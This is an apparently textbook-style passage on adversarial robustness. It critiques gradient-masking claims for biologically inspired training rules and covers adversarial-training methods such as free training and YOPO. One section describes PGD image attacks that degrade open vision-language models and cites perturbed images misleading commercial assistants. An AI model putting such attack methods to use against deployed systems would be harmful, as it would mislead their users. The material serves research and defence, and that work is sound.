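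Suppose a film-review classifier stores "good" as $(1.0, 0.2)$ and "great" as $(1.4, 0.9)$. An FGSM step of 0.1 might move the first to $(1.1, 0.3)$. That point is 0.14 from "good" and 0.67 from "great", so returning to the nearest word undoes the step. A PGD attack that did this after every step would never leave the original sentence. Replacing the word requires a jump several times longer than the step, and over that distance the linear estimate of the loss may be badly wrong. Readers would also notice the new word, unlike a pixel made one level darker.

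A failed attack on text is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues reached this conclusion about language models in a 2023 study cited in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025). Text attacks at the time often failed because they were too weak, while small changes to an image could still control models that accept images.

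### Open vision-language models

To answer a question about a picture, a vision-language model uses an image encoder to turn the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. Every step is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can backpropagate from the answer to the pixels and run ordinary PGD on the picture, leaving the question unchanged.

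Fox and colleagues did this in December 2025 with two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and tried to lower the models' accuracy without aiming for any particular wrong answer.

| Budget (grey levels of 255) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
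| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

They conclude, soundly, that both models are vulnerable. Their suggestion that Llama may be more robust because its accuracy fell by fewer points is doubtful. Llama scored far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports on the full dataset, probably because of how the team set it up, so it had less accuracy to lose. With a budget of 8 levels, it lost 23% of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost 10%.

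The attack was probably weak. A budget of 255 levels lets the attacker replace the photograph with any other picture, including a misleading one, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Guessing from the wording of the question and a lenient scoring rule may account for some of the correct answers. Llama's accuracy also rose between budgets of 8 and 128 levels, which should not happen if a larger budget makes the attack stronger. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points could explain part of that rise.

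PGD ran for only 5 to 30 steps, and both models used 16-bit arithmetic. The smallest positive number in that format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so an error signal can round to zero at a logit gap of about 17, compared with about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic. Fox and colleagues did not test whether this happened. They cite a 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of a single grey level could manipulate the output of another open model, OpenFlamingo. The accuracies in the table are therefore best treated as upper limits.

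Keeping the weights private does not remove the risk. In another 2023 study that Fox and colleagues cite, perturbed images caused two commercial systems, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, to describe pictures wrongly in 22% and 45% of cases respectively. Newer models have since replaced both. Greater size does not seem to help either. A 2024 study of several open models found that neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model made them more robust to PGD.

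## Networks trained with a different backward pass

Several research groups have reported that FGSM and PGD are far less effective against networks trained without exact backpropagation. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) repeats the claim and describes biologically inspired training rules as intrinsically robust to white-box and black-box attacks. If that were true in general, changing the training rule would be an easy defence.

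A training rule affects the trained network only through its weights, which determine the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of any image. If the forward pass is differentiable, an attacker who knows the weights can compute this gradient by backpropagating with the true transposed weights, even if training didn't use them. The rule can therefore protect the network only by producing weights that are harder to exploit. An attack that uses the rule's inexact feedback instead of the true gradient doesn't test whether the weights are harder to exploit.

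### How feedback alignment learns

Feedback alignment replaces the transposed weights in the error-signal recursion with a matrix $B$ of random numbers:

$$\delta^{(l)} = \big(B^{(l+1)} \delta^{(l+1)}\big) \odot \varphi'\big(z^{(l)}\big).$$

The random feedback matrix stays the same throughout training. Lillicrap and colleagues introduced the rule in 2016. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) summarises why it can work: the forward weights gradually align with the random feedback, so the error signals become useful.

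The alignment is poor in deep networks. Akrout cites measurements on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in which the weight updates from feedback alignment stayed more than 80 degrees from the true updates in most layers. To first order, an ℓ2 step at 80 degrees to the true gradient increases the loss by only $\cos 80° \approx 17\%$ as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

Those angles are for weight gradients, and the input gradient is probably less accurate. During training, the backward pass stops at the first hidden layer, so it never uses $B^{(1)}$, the random matrix that would carry the error signal to the pixels. Training therefore does not push the first layer's weights to align with $B^{(1)}$. An attack that uses this matrix multiplies the error signal by random numbers in the last step of its backward pass, even if the other layers have aligned well.

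### A wrong feedback weight on the example network

In the example network with one score, the true feedback weights from the output to the hidden units are 1 and −2. Suppose that the backward pass uses −0.5 in place of 1, while the forward weights stay as they are. The network then gives the same score to every input as before, but the gradient computed at $(1, 1)$ has the wrong sign:

| | Feedback weight 1 (true) | Feedback weight −0.5 |
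|---|---|---|
| Output error signal | −0.182 | −0.182 |
| Hidden error signal | (−0.182, 0) | (0.091, 0) |
| Computed input gradient | (−0.182, −0.091) | (0.091, 0.046) |
| FGSM result, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | (0.6, 0.6) | (1.4, 1.4) |
| Score at the result | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Loss at the result | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The loss at the original input is 0.20, so the attack makes the network more confident in the right answer. PGD with steps of 0.2 reaches $(1.4, 1.4)$ after two steps and stays there. A larger budget only raises the score further. A plot of accuracy against budget would be flat for this input, although some perturbation within a budget of about 0.26 changes the predicted label.

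This mistake is easy to make in software without noticing. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Different forward and backward weights*, a user describes writing a custom layer whose backward method computes the gradient for the layer's input from a different set of weights. An attack library that gets the input gradient from PyTorch will use whatever that method returns. Copying the trained forward weights into ordinary layers and running PGD on the copy avoids the problem. The copy gives the same output as the original for every image, so any adversarial example found on the copy also works on the original.

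### Attacks through the training feedback

Akrout trained small convolutional networks with backpropagation and with feedback alignment, then attacked them with FGSM, the basic iterative method and its momentum version. On MNIST, the feedback-alignment network kept about 97% accuracy at every perturbation budget from 0 to 1, while the backpropagation network fell to 0%. According to the paper, the attacks on the feedback-alignment network used the random feedback weights from training.

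On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attack change any pixel to any value, so the flat curve is itself a sign of gradient masking. Either the attack hardly changed the images, or it changed them in ways that didn't lower the network's accuracy, as in the example.

In a more informative test, Akrout computed adversarial examples on the backpropagation network and tested them on the feedback-alignment network. They fooled it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples for the feedback-alignment network therefore existed within the budgets tested, but attacks using its own feedback had failed to find them. Examples made with the random feedback did not fool the backpropagation network on MNIST. They did on CIFAR-10 as the budget grew, but the smallest budget tested there was 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, and changes that large can cause misclassification even when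 their direction is poorly chosen.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, extended the comparison with BioTorch, a software library for such training rules. Besides feedback alignment, they tested direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every layer through a separate random matrix. They also tested three sign-symmetry rules, which keep the sign of each true weight in the backward pass and discard its size. The table gives error rates on unaltered images, for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one on ImageNet:

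| Training rule | Backward matrix | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | True transposed weights | 8.63% | 30.39% |
| Sign-symmetry, uniform | True signs, equal sizes | 10.05% | 34.97% |
| Sign-symmetry, redrawn | True signs, random sizes redrawn after each update | 11.02% | 37.21% |
| Sign-symmetry, fixed | True signs, fixed random sizes | 11.20% | 36.50% |
| Feedback alignment | Fixed random matrix | 32.16% | 85.25% |
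| Direct feedback alignment | Fixed random matrix from the output | 45.94% | 82.45% |

On CIFAR-10, a different optimiser, Adam, reduced the errors of the last two rules to 29.59% and 32.16%.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout then ran FGSM and three versions of PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbation budgets up to 0.1. Accuracy hardly fell for networks trained with the two rules that use fully random feedback. It fell for those trained with backpropagation or sign-symmetry, though less when sign-symmetry used random magnitudes. The networks that did worst on unaltered images looked the most robust, which they interpreted as the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

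A simpler explanation is that training and attack may have used the same inexact backward pass. The less accurate that pass is, the worse the network learns and the weaker the attack becomes. The paper doesn't explicitly say which gradient its attacks used, but it says that noise in the training rules' gradients should make white-box attacks less effective, which makes sense only if the attacks used the training feedback. One of the PGD versions averages the gradient over several passes, but this doesn't help here because a fixed wrong matrix produces the same error on every pass.

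The black-box tests partly support this explanation. The alternative rules gave no improvement over backpropagation under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But feedback alignment and the sign-symmetry rules were more robust than backpropagation under an attack that changes one to five pixels by any amount. This attack doesn't use gradients either, so masking cannot explain the result. However, the black-box tests covered only 500 images, and resistance to changes in five pixels is weak evidence of resistance to small changes in all of them.

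### Sign-symmetry as fine-tuning

Feedback with the right signs can still give PGD the wrong step. In the example network, sign-symmetric feedback gives a gradient of $(-0.182, -0.182)$ at $(1, 1)$. Both signs are correct, so FGSM takes its usual step. At $(0.8, 0.8)$, where the second hidden unit is on, the computed gradient is $(-0.54, 0)$ instead of the true $(-1.34, 0.40)$. The two hidden units' contributions to the second input cancel because the feedback uses the same size for weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. With a budget of 0.4 and steps of 0.2, PGD therefore stalls at $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is 0, while with the true weights it reaches a score of −0.9.

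In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) took image classifiers trained on ImageNet with backpropagation and fine-tuned copies for new tasks, some with backpropagation and some with sign-symmetry. Both groups had similar accuracy on unaltered images, so sign-symmetry avoided the main weakness of feedback alignment. Under FGSM and five-step PGD, the sign-symmetry networks were up to 72 percentage points more accurate.

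That gap is suspiciously large, because both kinds of network started from the same pre-trained weights and were fine-tuned with a learning rate of only $10^{-5}$ everywhere except the last layer. Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to the approximate gradients, which they say obfuscate the exact ones. This implies that their attacks also used the training feedback, because the approximation has no effect on an attacker who uses the true weights.

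To their credit, they included two controls that need only the network's predicted labels, the boundary attack and a more query-efficient method called HopSkipJump. They found no consistent advantage for any rule. Averaging their results over three architectures and three datasets gives the following accuracies:

| Fine-tuning rule | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 27% | 28% |
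| Sign-symmetry, uniform | 22% | 26% |
| Sign-symmetry, fixed random sizes | 29% | 25% |
| Sign-symmetry, redrawn random sizes | 27% | 21% |

The individual results are very noisy. Nearly every accuracy in the published tables is a multiple of 1/32 after rounding, which suggests that each came from a single batch of 32 images, although the paper mentions 5,000 attacked images per dataset. With 32 images, the standard error on an accuracy of 50% is about 9 points. Even so, the averages don't show the large advantage seen under FGSM and PGD.

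A second experiment, on image retrieval, used budgets up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture the same mid-grey. The sign-symmetry networks still kept a mean average precision of about 40% on ImageNet, and the backpropagation network kept about 12%, so the attacks were clearly far from the worst case.

Berriche and colleagues suggest that a fair comparison would need attacks designed for biologically plausible training rules. Ordinary PGD, with gradients backpropagated through the forward weights, would already be such an attack, but neither they nor the two earlier studies report running it.

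The same ambiguity affects newer learning rules. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy under PGD stayed stable with its rule up to a perturbation of 0.1, while the accuracy of a network trained with backpropagation fell sharply. Accuracy could also stay stable because PGD followed a misdirected gradient, even if the network was not robust. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) guards against this by adding Square Attack and AutoAttack to its tests of another brain-inspired rule.

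### Optical hardware with an unknown matrix

Feedback alignment hides nothing from someone who has the weights. A defence from LightOn, a French company, does hide something, because part of the forward pass takes place in an optical device whose weights nobody knows. The device shines light through a scattering material and measures the intensity that comes out, which amounts to computing

$$m = |Ux|^2,$$

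where $U$ is a fixed matrix of random complex numbers and $x$ is a list of zeros and ones.

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, placed the device after the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier. They could not backpropagate through it either, so they trained the layers below it with direct feedback alignment. They could attack the network either by skipping the device in the backward pass and using the training feedback, or by replacing $U$ with another random matrix and the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. Under PGD, the defended network was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one, and attacks using the replacement matrix worked no better than those using the training feedback.

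They call this a white-box setting, but an attacker who lacks the weights of a whole layer has only partial knowledge, which NIST would call gray-box. The defence depends on keeping those weights secret. An attacker with direct access to the device can estimate $U$ from its responses to chosen inputs. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000 entries, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to reach a relative error of 32% and 19 hours to reach 8%.

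The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries, and the white-box experiments used a matrix of only 512 by 8,000. If this holds at that size, reaching an error of 8% would take minutes rather than hours. The defender can respond by regularly changing the matrix, for instance by altering the light's wavelength, and then fine-tuning the classifier.

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) added the same hardware to nine networks that already had defences, most based on adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose for all nine when the attack used a guessed matrix in place of $U$ in the backward pass. They then simulated the device to give the attacker the true matrix, and the defended network's accuracy dropped sharply.

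They also tested partial knowledge by blending the true matrix with a random one, $R$:

$$U' = \alpha U + (1 - \alpha) R.$$

As $\alpha$ rose, the attack went abruptly from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, so even a crude estimate of $U$ could be enough. Existing recovery methods did not reach that point in the tests, because they search for a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs, which need not be close to $U$. The attacks weakened the defence, but the network stayed more robust than it was without the device. The protection thus depends on how well attackers can recover $U$, so better recovery methods could remove it.

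### Whether the training rule finds safer weights

A training rule might lead to a more robust network even if its feedback is useless to an attacker. Vardi and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient training can be biased toward fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. According to *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Robertson and Koyejo found in 2023 that feedback alignment has a qualitatively different implicit bias. This difference could make the weights less fragile, but it might not.

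The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Cappelli and colleagues removed parts of the optical defence one at a time while keeping accuracy on unaltered images similar. Their black-box attacks included two that estimate the input gradient by querying the network. Such an estimate reflects the forward function, regardless of the feedback used in training. Direct feedback alignment alone gave no protection against these attacks. Cappelli and colleagues found this unsurprising because they regard the rule as a noisy approximation of backpropagation that has little effect on the final network.

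Adding both the conversion to zeros and ones and the random projection did lower the success rate of one gradient-estimation attack by about 20 percentage points. Those two steps change the forward function, so they protect the network differently than inexact feedback does. The strongest black-box attack, a combinatorial search with up to 15,000 queries, still succeeded on 70% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for the ordinary network.

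The training rule did better against transfer attacks. Even without the optical device, PGD examples computed on an ordinary network fooled the network trained with direct feedback alignment less often than they fooled another ordinary network. Adding the device made the network slightly easier to fool. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that the rule leads to a different optimum, whose features are robust to attacks aimed at the features of ordinary networks.

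The networks may well differ in this way, but the difference does not necessarily mean greater robustness. An attacker who knows how the target was trained can train a substitute with the same rule. Akrout's transfer result also limits how far the finding generalises, since ordinary adversarial examples fooled the network trained with feedback alignment.

In the *ROPUST* experiments, accuracy under attack fell considerably when Cappelli and colleagues replaced direct feedback alignment with backpropagation. They take this as evidence that direct feedback alignment produces partly robust features. Under Square Attack, however, none of the defence's components accounted for its advantage. Retraining the last layer of an already robust network on ordinary images gave the same gain without any special hardware or training rule, and they could not explain why. A study that reports better results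 under Square Attack after fine-tuning therefore needs a control network with the same layers retrained by backpropagation.

### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, a theory of the brain that also works as a training rule, each layer predicts the activity of the next one. Training fixes the input at the image and the output at the correct label, then adjusts the activities in between to make the prediction errors small. Only then does it update the weights. The quantity it minimises is

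$$E = \frac{1}{2} \sum_l \big\| a_l - f(a_{l-1}, \theta_l) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $a_l$ is the activity of layer $l$ and $f(a_{l-1}, \theta_l)$ is the prediction from the layer below.

At test time there is no label, so the output is free to change. The minimum of $E$ is then zero, and the network reaches it by setting every activity equal to its prediction, which is the same as an ordinary forward pass. In the example network, the hidden activities $(1.5, 0)$ and the score 1.5 make every prediction error zero.

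Cardoni and Leroux (2025), in *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, rely on this equivalence to switch training rules partway through. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, turned all the images upside down, and continued training with predictive coding. The network reached 87.7% accuracy on the upside-down images, compared with 87.2% when retrained with backpropagation. FGSM and PGD work on such a network without modification because, although predictive coding may produce different weights, the attacker can still compute the input gradient by backpropagation.

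A predictive coding network can also act as a filter that corrects images before another network classifies them. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) trained one to generate images from labels. The filter starts from the attacked image and changes its pixels until the prediction errors settle. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it reduced a convolutional classifier's error rate from nearly 100% to 17%. Against FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, the average error rate fell only from 76% to 53%, and Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the filter as ineffective against these three attacks.

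A plausible explanation for the difference is that the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error, so its images lie just past the decision boundary and a slight correction can bring them back. Attacks that use the whole perturbation budget push the image farther.

The tests also favoured the defence in two ways. These figures cover only images that the filter network could classify, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23%. The attacks targeted only the classifier, whereas a real attacker could backpropagate through the filter's settling process or treat it as a line of slope 1, as in the attack on PixelDefend.

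### Spiking networks and surrogate gradients

Spiking networks have a different forward pass both in training and at test time. A spiking unit adds up its inputs over several time steps in a running total called the membrane potential. The unit outputs 1 (a spike) when the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The output is a step function of the potential, so exact backpropagation would give an input gradient of zero.

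Training therefore uses a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the step, and the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. One common choice, for a potential $u$ measured from the threshold, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\pi u)^2},$$

which is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. An attacker can use the same trick, since it is the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against other defences with jumps. But there is no true gradient to compare the result with, so a failed attack may only mean that the surrogate was a poor choice.

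The example network doesn't spike, but it shows how much this choice can matter. At $(1, 1)$, FGSM with a budget of 0.4 fails because the second hidden unit is 0.1 below its threshold, where its exact slope is zero. If the attacker instead uses the slope from the curve above, 0.91, the computed gradient becomes $(-0.85, 0.24)$, and a single step of 0.4 lands on $(0.6, 1.4)$, the worst input in the box. A surrogate that drops to zero within 0.05 of the threshold would also give this unit a slope of zero, and FGSM would still fail.

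Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, defend spiking networks by making the surrogate gradient smaller. Their surrogate is a triangle that is zero when the potential is more than $\gamma$ away from the threshold. If the potentials follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ (again measured from the threshold) and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that falls inside this window is

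$$\Omega = \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu + \gamma}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu - \gamma}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training penalty reduces $\Omega$. With $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, for example, moving the mean from the threshold to 1.5 below it lowers the share from 68% to 30%.

On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 20.55%, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 8.55%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 91.63%, about the same as for the other methods.

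Part of this gain could be genuine. A spike appears or disappears only when a perturbation carries the potential across the threshold, so potentials farther from it need a larger perturbation. But moving potentials out of the window also hides those units from an attack that uses the same surrogate, much as saturated units hid the gradient in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. An attacker can use a wider window, because the surrogate is not part of the forward pass. Jiang and colleagues report that the improvement holds for several ways of approximating the gradient, which suggests that some of it is real.

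Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, argue that some spiking networks are robust without any defence. They tested SEW-ResNet, a spiking version of a residual network, with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of PGD. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with the published results of SNN-RAT, a defence based on adversarial training:

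| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-RAT | 92.69% | 50.78% | 22.71% |
| SEW-ResNet50, max-pooling | 73.34% | 51.09% | 40.55% |
| SEW-ResNet50, average pooling | 75.28% | 49.88% | 33.29% |

They attribute the robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. To first order, an FGSM step raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, while random signs of the same size typically change it by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If only $k$ entries of the gradient are nonzero, then

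$$\|g\|_1 \le \sqrt{k}\, \|g\|_2,$$

so a sparser gradient limits how much better a well-aimed perturbation can be than random noise.

Their main evidence comes from replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which instead sends a share of the error signal to every unit in a patch. This made the gradients denser, raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2 percentage points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 7. Luu and Luu found the same pattern in all three network sizes and on all three datasets they tested. They also checked that the gradients had a stable size, to rule out masking.

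The size check rules out vanishing gradients but not misdirected ones. With the feedback weight of −0.5, for example, the example network's gradient was half its true size and pointed the wrong way. The pooling experiment has a similar limitation, because changing the pooling alters both the network and the gradient available to the attacker. If average pooling gives PGD a better surrogate gradient, accuracy under attack would fall even if the network had become no easier to fool. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' ordinary networks, where the attacker had the exact gradient, average pooling was instead associated with greater robustness.

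The sparsity also seems too low to explain the whole effect. In the smallest SEW-ResNet, 38% of the gradient entries were zero at the max-pooling layers. If the same share of the input gradient were zero, $\sqrt{k}$ would be only about a fifth smaller than for a fully dense gradient.

Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results, since they tested only with FGSM and PGD. They call for stronger attacks designed for spiking networks, especially networks whose gradients are so sparse that the usual white-box attacks fail.

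## Training that makes the input gradient less useful to an attacker

Adversarial training changes the weights so that small perturbations do less damage. At every step it attacks the training images using the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, and most methods for speeding it up reuse error signals that backpropagation has already computed.

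### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues combine the trainer's problem and the attacker's problem in one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + r, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is training on whatever the attack finds.

The best perturbation depends on the weights, so it might seem that the trainer has to differentiate through the whole attack. A theorem by John Danskin says when this is unnecessary. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the inner maximum on one image. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, and that the loss has a gradient with respect to $\theta$ that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $r$. If a single perturbation $r^*$ reaches the maximum, then

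$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + r^*, y).$$

The trainer can therefore treat the attacked image as a fixed input and backpropagate as usual. A small change in the weights may shift the best perturbation, but $r^*$ was already at a maximum, so the shift does not change the loss to first order.

The example network with one score shows what this does. With a budget of 0.4 around $(1, 1)$, the worst score in the box is −0.9. The table gives the worst score after one update of the two output weights, with a learning rate of 0.5:

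| Input used for the update | Score there before | Worst score in the box after |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.72 |
| FGSM result, (0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 | −0.58 |
| PGD result, (0.6, 1.4) | −0.9 | 0.13 |

Only the update at the PGD result makes the label correct throughout the box. This is partly because the loss is highest there, which makes the step longer. Also, the update at the original input can't change the second hidden unit's output weight, because that unit is off at that input.

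Real networks violate the theorem's conditions. ReLUs have kinks, but Mądry and colleagues dismiss this problem because training should almost never land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima rather than the global one. They argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update still helps against an attacker confined to that region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation can be zero, which would stop training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

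A different problem arises when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues conclude from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof only shows that stepping along the gradient raises it. Suppose two tied perturbations have weight gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. A step of $-0.1 \times (1, 1)$ lowers the first loss by 0.2 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which looks for the best weighted combination of the gradients. Here, two thirds of the first plus one third of the second gives $(0, 1)$, and a step against that lowers both losses.

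In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, so the method worked despite these gaps in the theory.

### Early results

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-perturbed digits. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, because random changes mostly cancel out. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. But the FGSM-trained network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong, and it was tested only against the attack used in training.

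Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead. Their networks correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered MNIST images and 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Under the team's strongest PGD attacks, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

The results of PGD training depended on the size of the network. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

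The MNIST network's first layer shows one way to resist small changes. Only 3 of its 32 filters had any nonzero weights, and each of those had just one. Such a filter computes $\max(0, ax - b)$ from a single pixel, so for positive $a$ and $b$ it outputs zero for every pixel darker than $b/a$. If a pixel is more than $\epsilon$ below that threshold, changing it by up to $\epsilon$ doesn't affect the filter's output. The derivative there is zero because the function is flat, not because of rounding. When the team built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

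### Gradient penalties and double backpropagation

Training on FGSM examples is nearly the same as penalising the size of the input gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the ordinary and perturbed losses equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(\theta, x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), y\big), \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

To first order, the FGSM step raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. Substituting this gives

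$$L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \|g\|_1.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same result for any norm, with the dual norm of the gradient as the penalty. For an ℓ2 budget the penalty is $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_2$, which they identify with double backpropagation, a method Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991. Drucker and LeCun thought that making networks slightly less sensitive to their inputs would help them generalise better.

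The name describes the computation. One backward pass produces $g$. To reduce the penalty, the trainer also needs its gradient with respect to the weights,

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_1 = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, \nabla_\theta \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

and this takes a second backward pass through the operations of the first. FGSM training avoids differentiating the backward pass. Expanding the weight gradient at the perturbed image gives

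$$\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), y\big) \approx \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y),$$

which contains the same sum, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth loss.

The gradient penalty and the FGSM mixture match only for small $\epsilon$. On the example network, both objectives equal 0.207 at $\epsilon = 0.04$. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the gradient penalty gives 0.256 and the FGSM mixture gives 0.378, because the larger perturbation switches on the second hidden unit.

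Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with each method at many strengths. Networks trained with a penalty and those trained on the corresponding attack had almost the same gradient sizes, accuracy and vulnerability. The choice between penalising the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ2 norm made hardly any difference, and even training on 7-step PGD gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. However, their test attack had a budget of only about 1.3 grey levels, where the linear approximation is most accurate.

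Training can also reduce a penalty on the loss gradient for correctly classified images just by scaling up the logits, which does not move the decision boundary.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst input, so adversarial training minimises the exact worst-case loss, in effect subtracting $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from every margin. This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, but the effect of the subtraction fades once the margin is large, while the effect of weight decay does not. In Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout networks, a first-layer weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%, while adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

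### Free adversarial training

Training against $K$-step PGD takes $K$ forward and backward passes for the attack and one more for the weight update, so it needs about $K + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) removed almost all of the extra computation by using each backward pass twice, since the first layer's error signal gives both the weight gradient and the input gradient. The method updates the weights with the weight gradient and the perturbation $r$ with the sign of the input gradient. Each pass allows only one attack step, so the method repeats each batch of images $m$ times and divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$. The perturbation carries over between repetitions and from one batch to the next. Each attack step is slightly out of date because it uses the gradient from before the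 weight update.

Training a CIFAR-10 network with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. Awad and colleagues used the method to train the robust models in their 2025 transfer experiments.

### YOPO

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) saves computation differently. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so the method, YOPO, runs one full pass and stores $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. It then updates the image $n$ times using only the first layer, with $p$ held fixed. After $m$ such rounds, it updates the weights once, using the sum of the weight gradients from all rounds.

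On the example network, let the first layer include its ReLU. At $(1, 1)$ the stored gradient is $p = (-0.182, 0.365)$. The second unit is off, so the input gradient is $(-0.182, -0.091)$, and a signed step of 0.2 leads to $(0.8, 0.8)$. There the second unit is on. With the same $p$, the first layer now gives

$$(1 \times -0.182 - 2 \times 0.365, \;\; 0.5 \times -0.182 + 1 \times 0.365) = (-0.912, 0.274).$$

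The true gradient is $(-1.34, 0.40)$, which has the same direction, so YOPO follows the same path as PGD to the worst corner, with one full pass instead of four. If YOPO had stored the error signal before the ReLU, $(-0.182, 0)$, every step would have repeated the FGSM direction, and the attack would have ended at $(0.6, 0.6)$.

This is exact here because everything after the first layer is linear. In a deeper network, later units also switch on and off, so the frozen gradient becomes less accurate as the attack changes the image. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyses YOPO as training with inexact gradients and proves, under assumptions about the loss, that it still converges.

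Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a large CIFAR-10 network:

| Training | Full passes per batch for the attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 95.0% | 0% | 233 |
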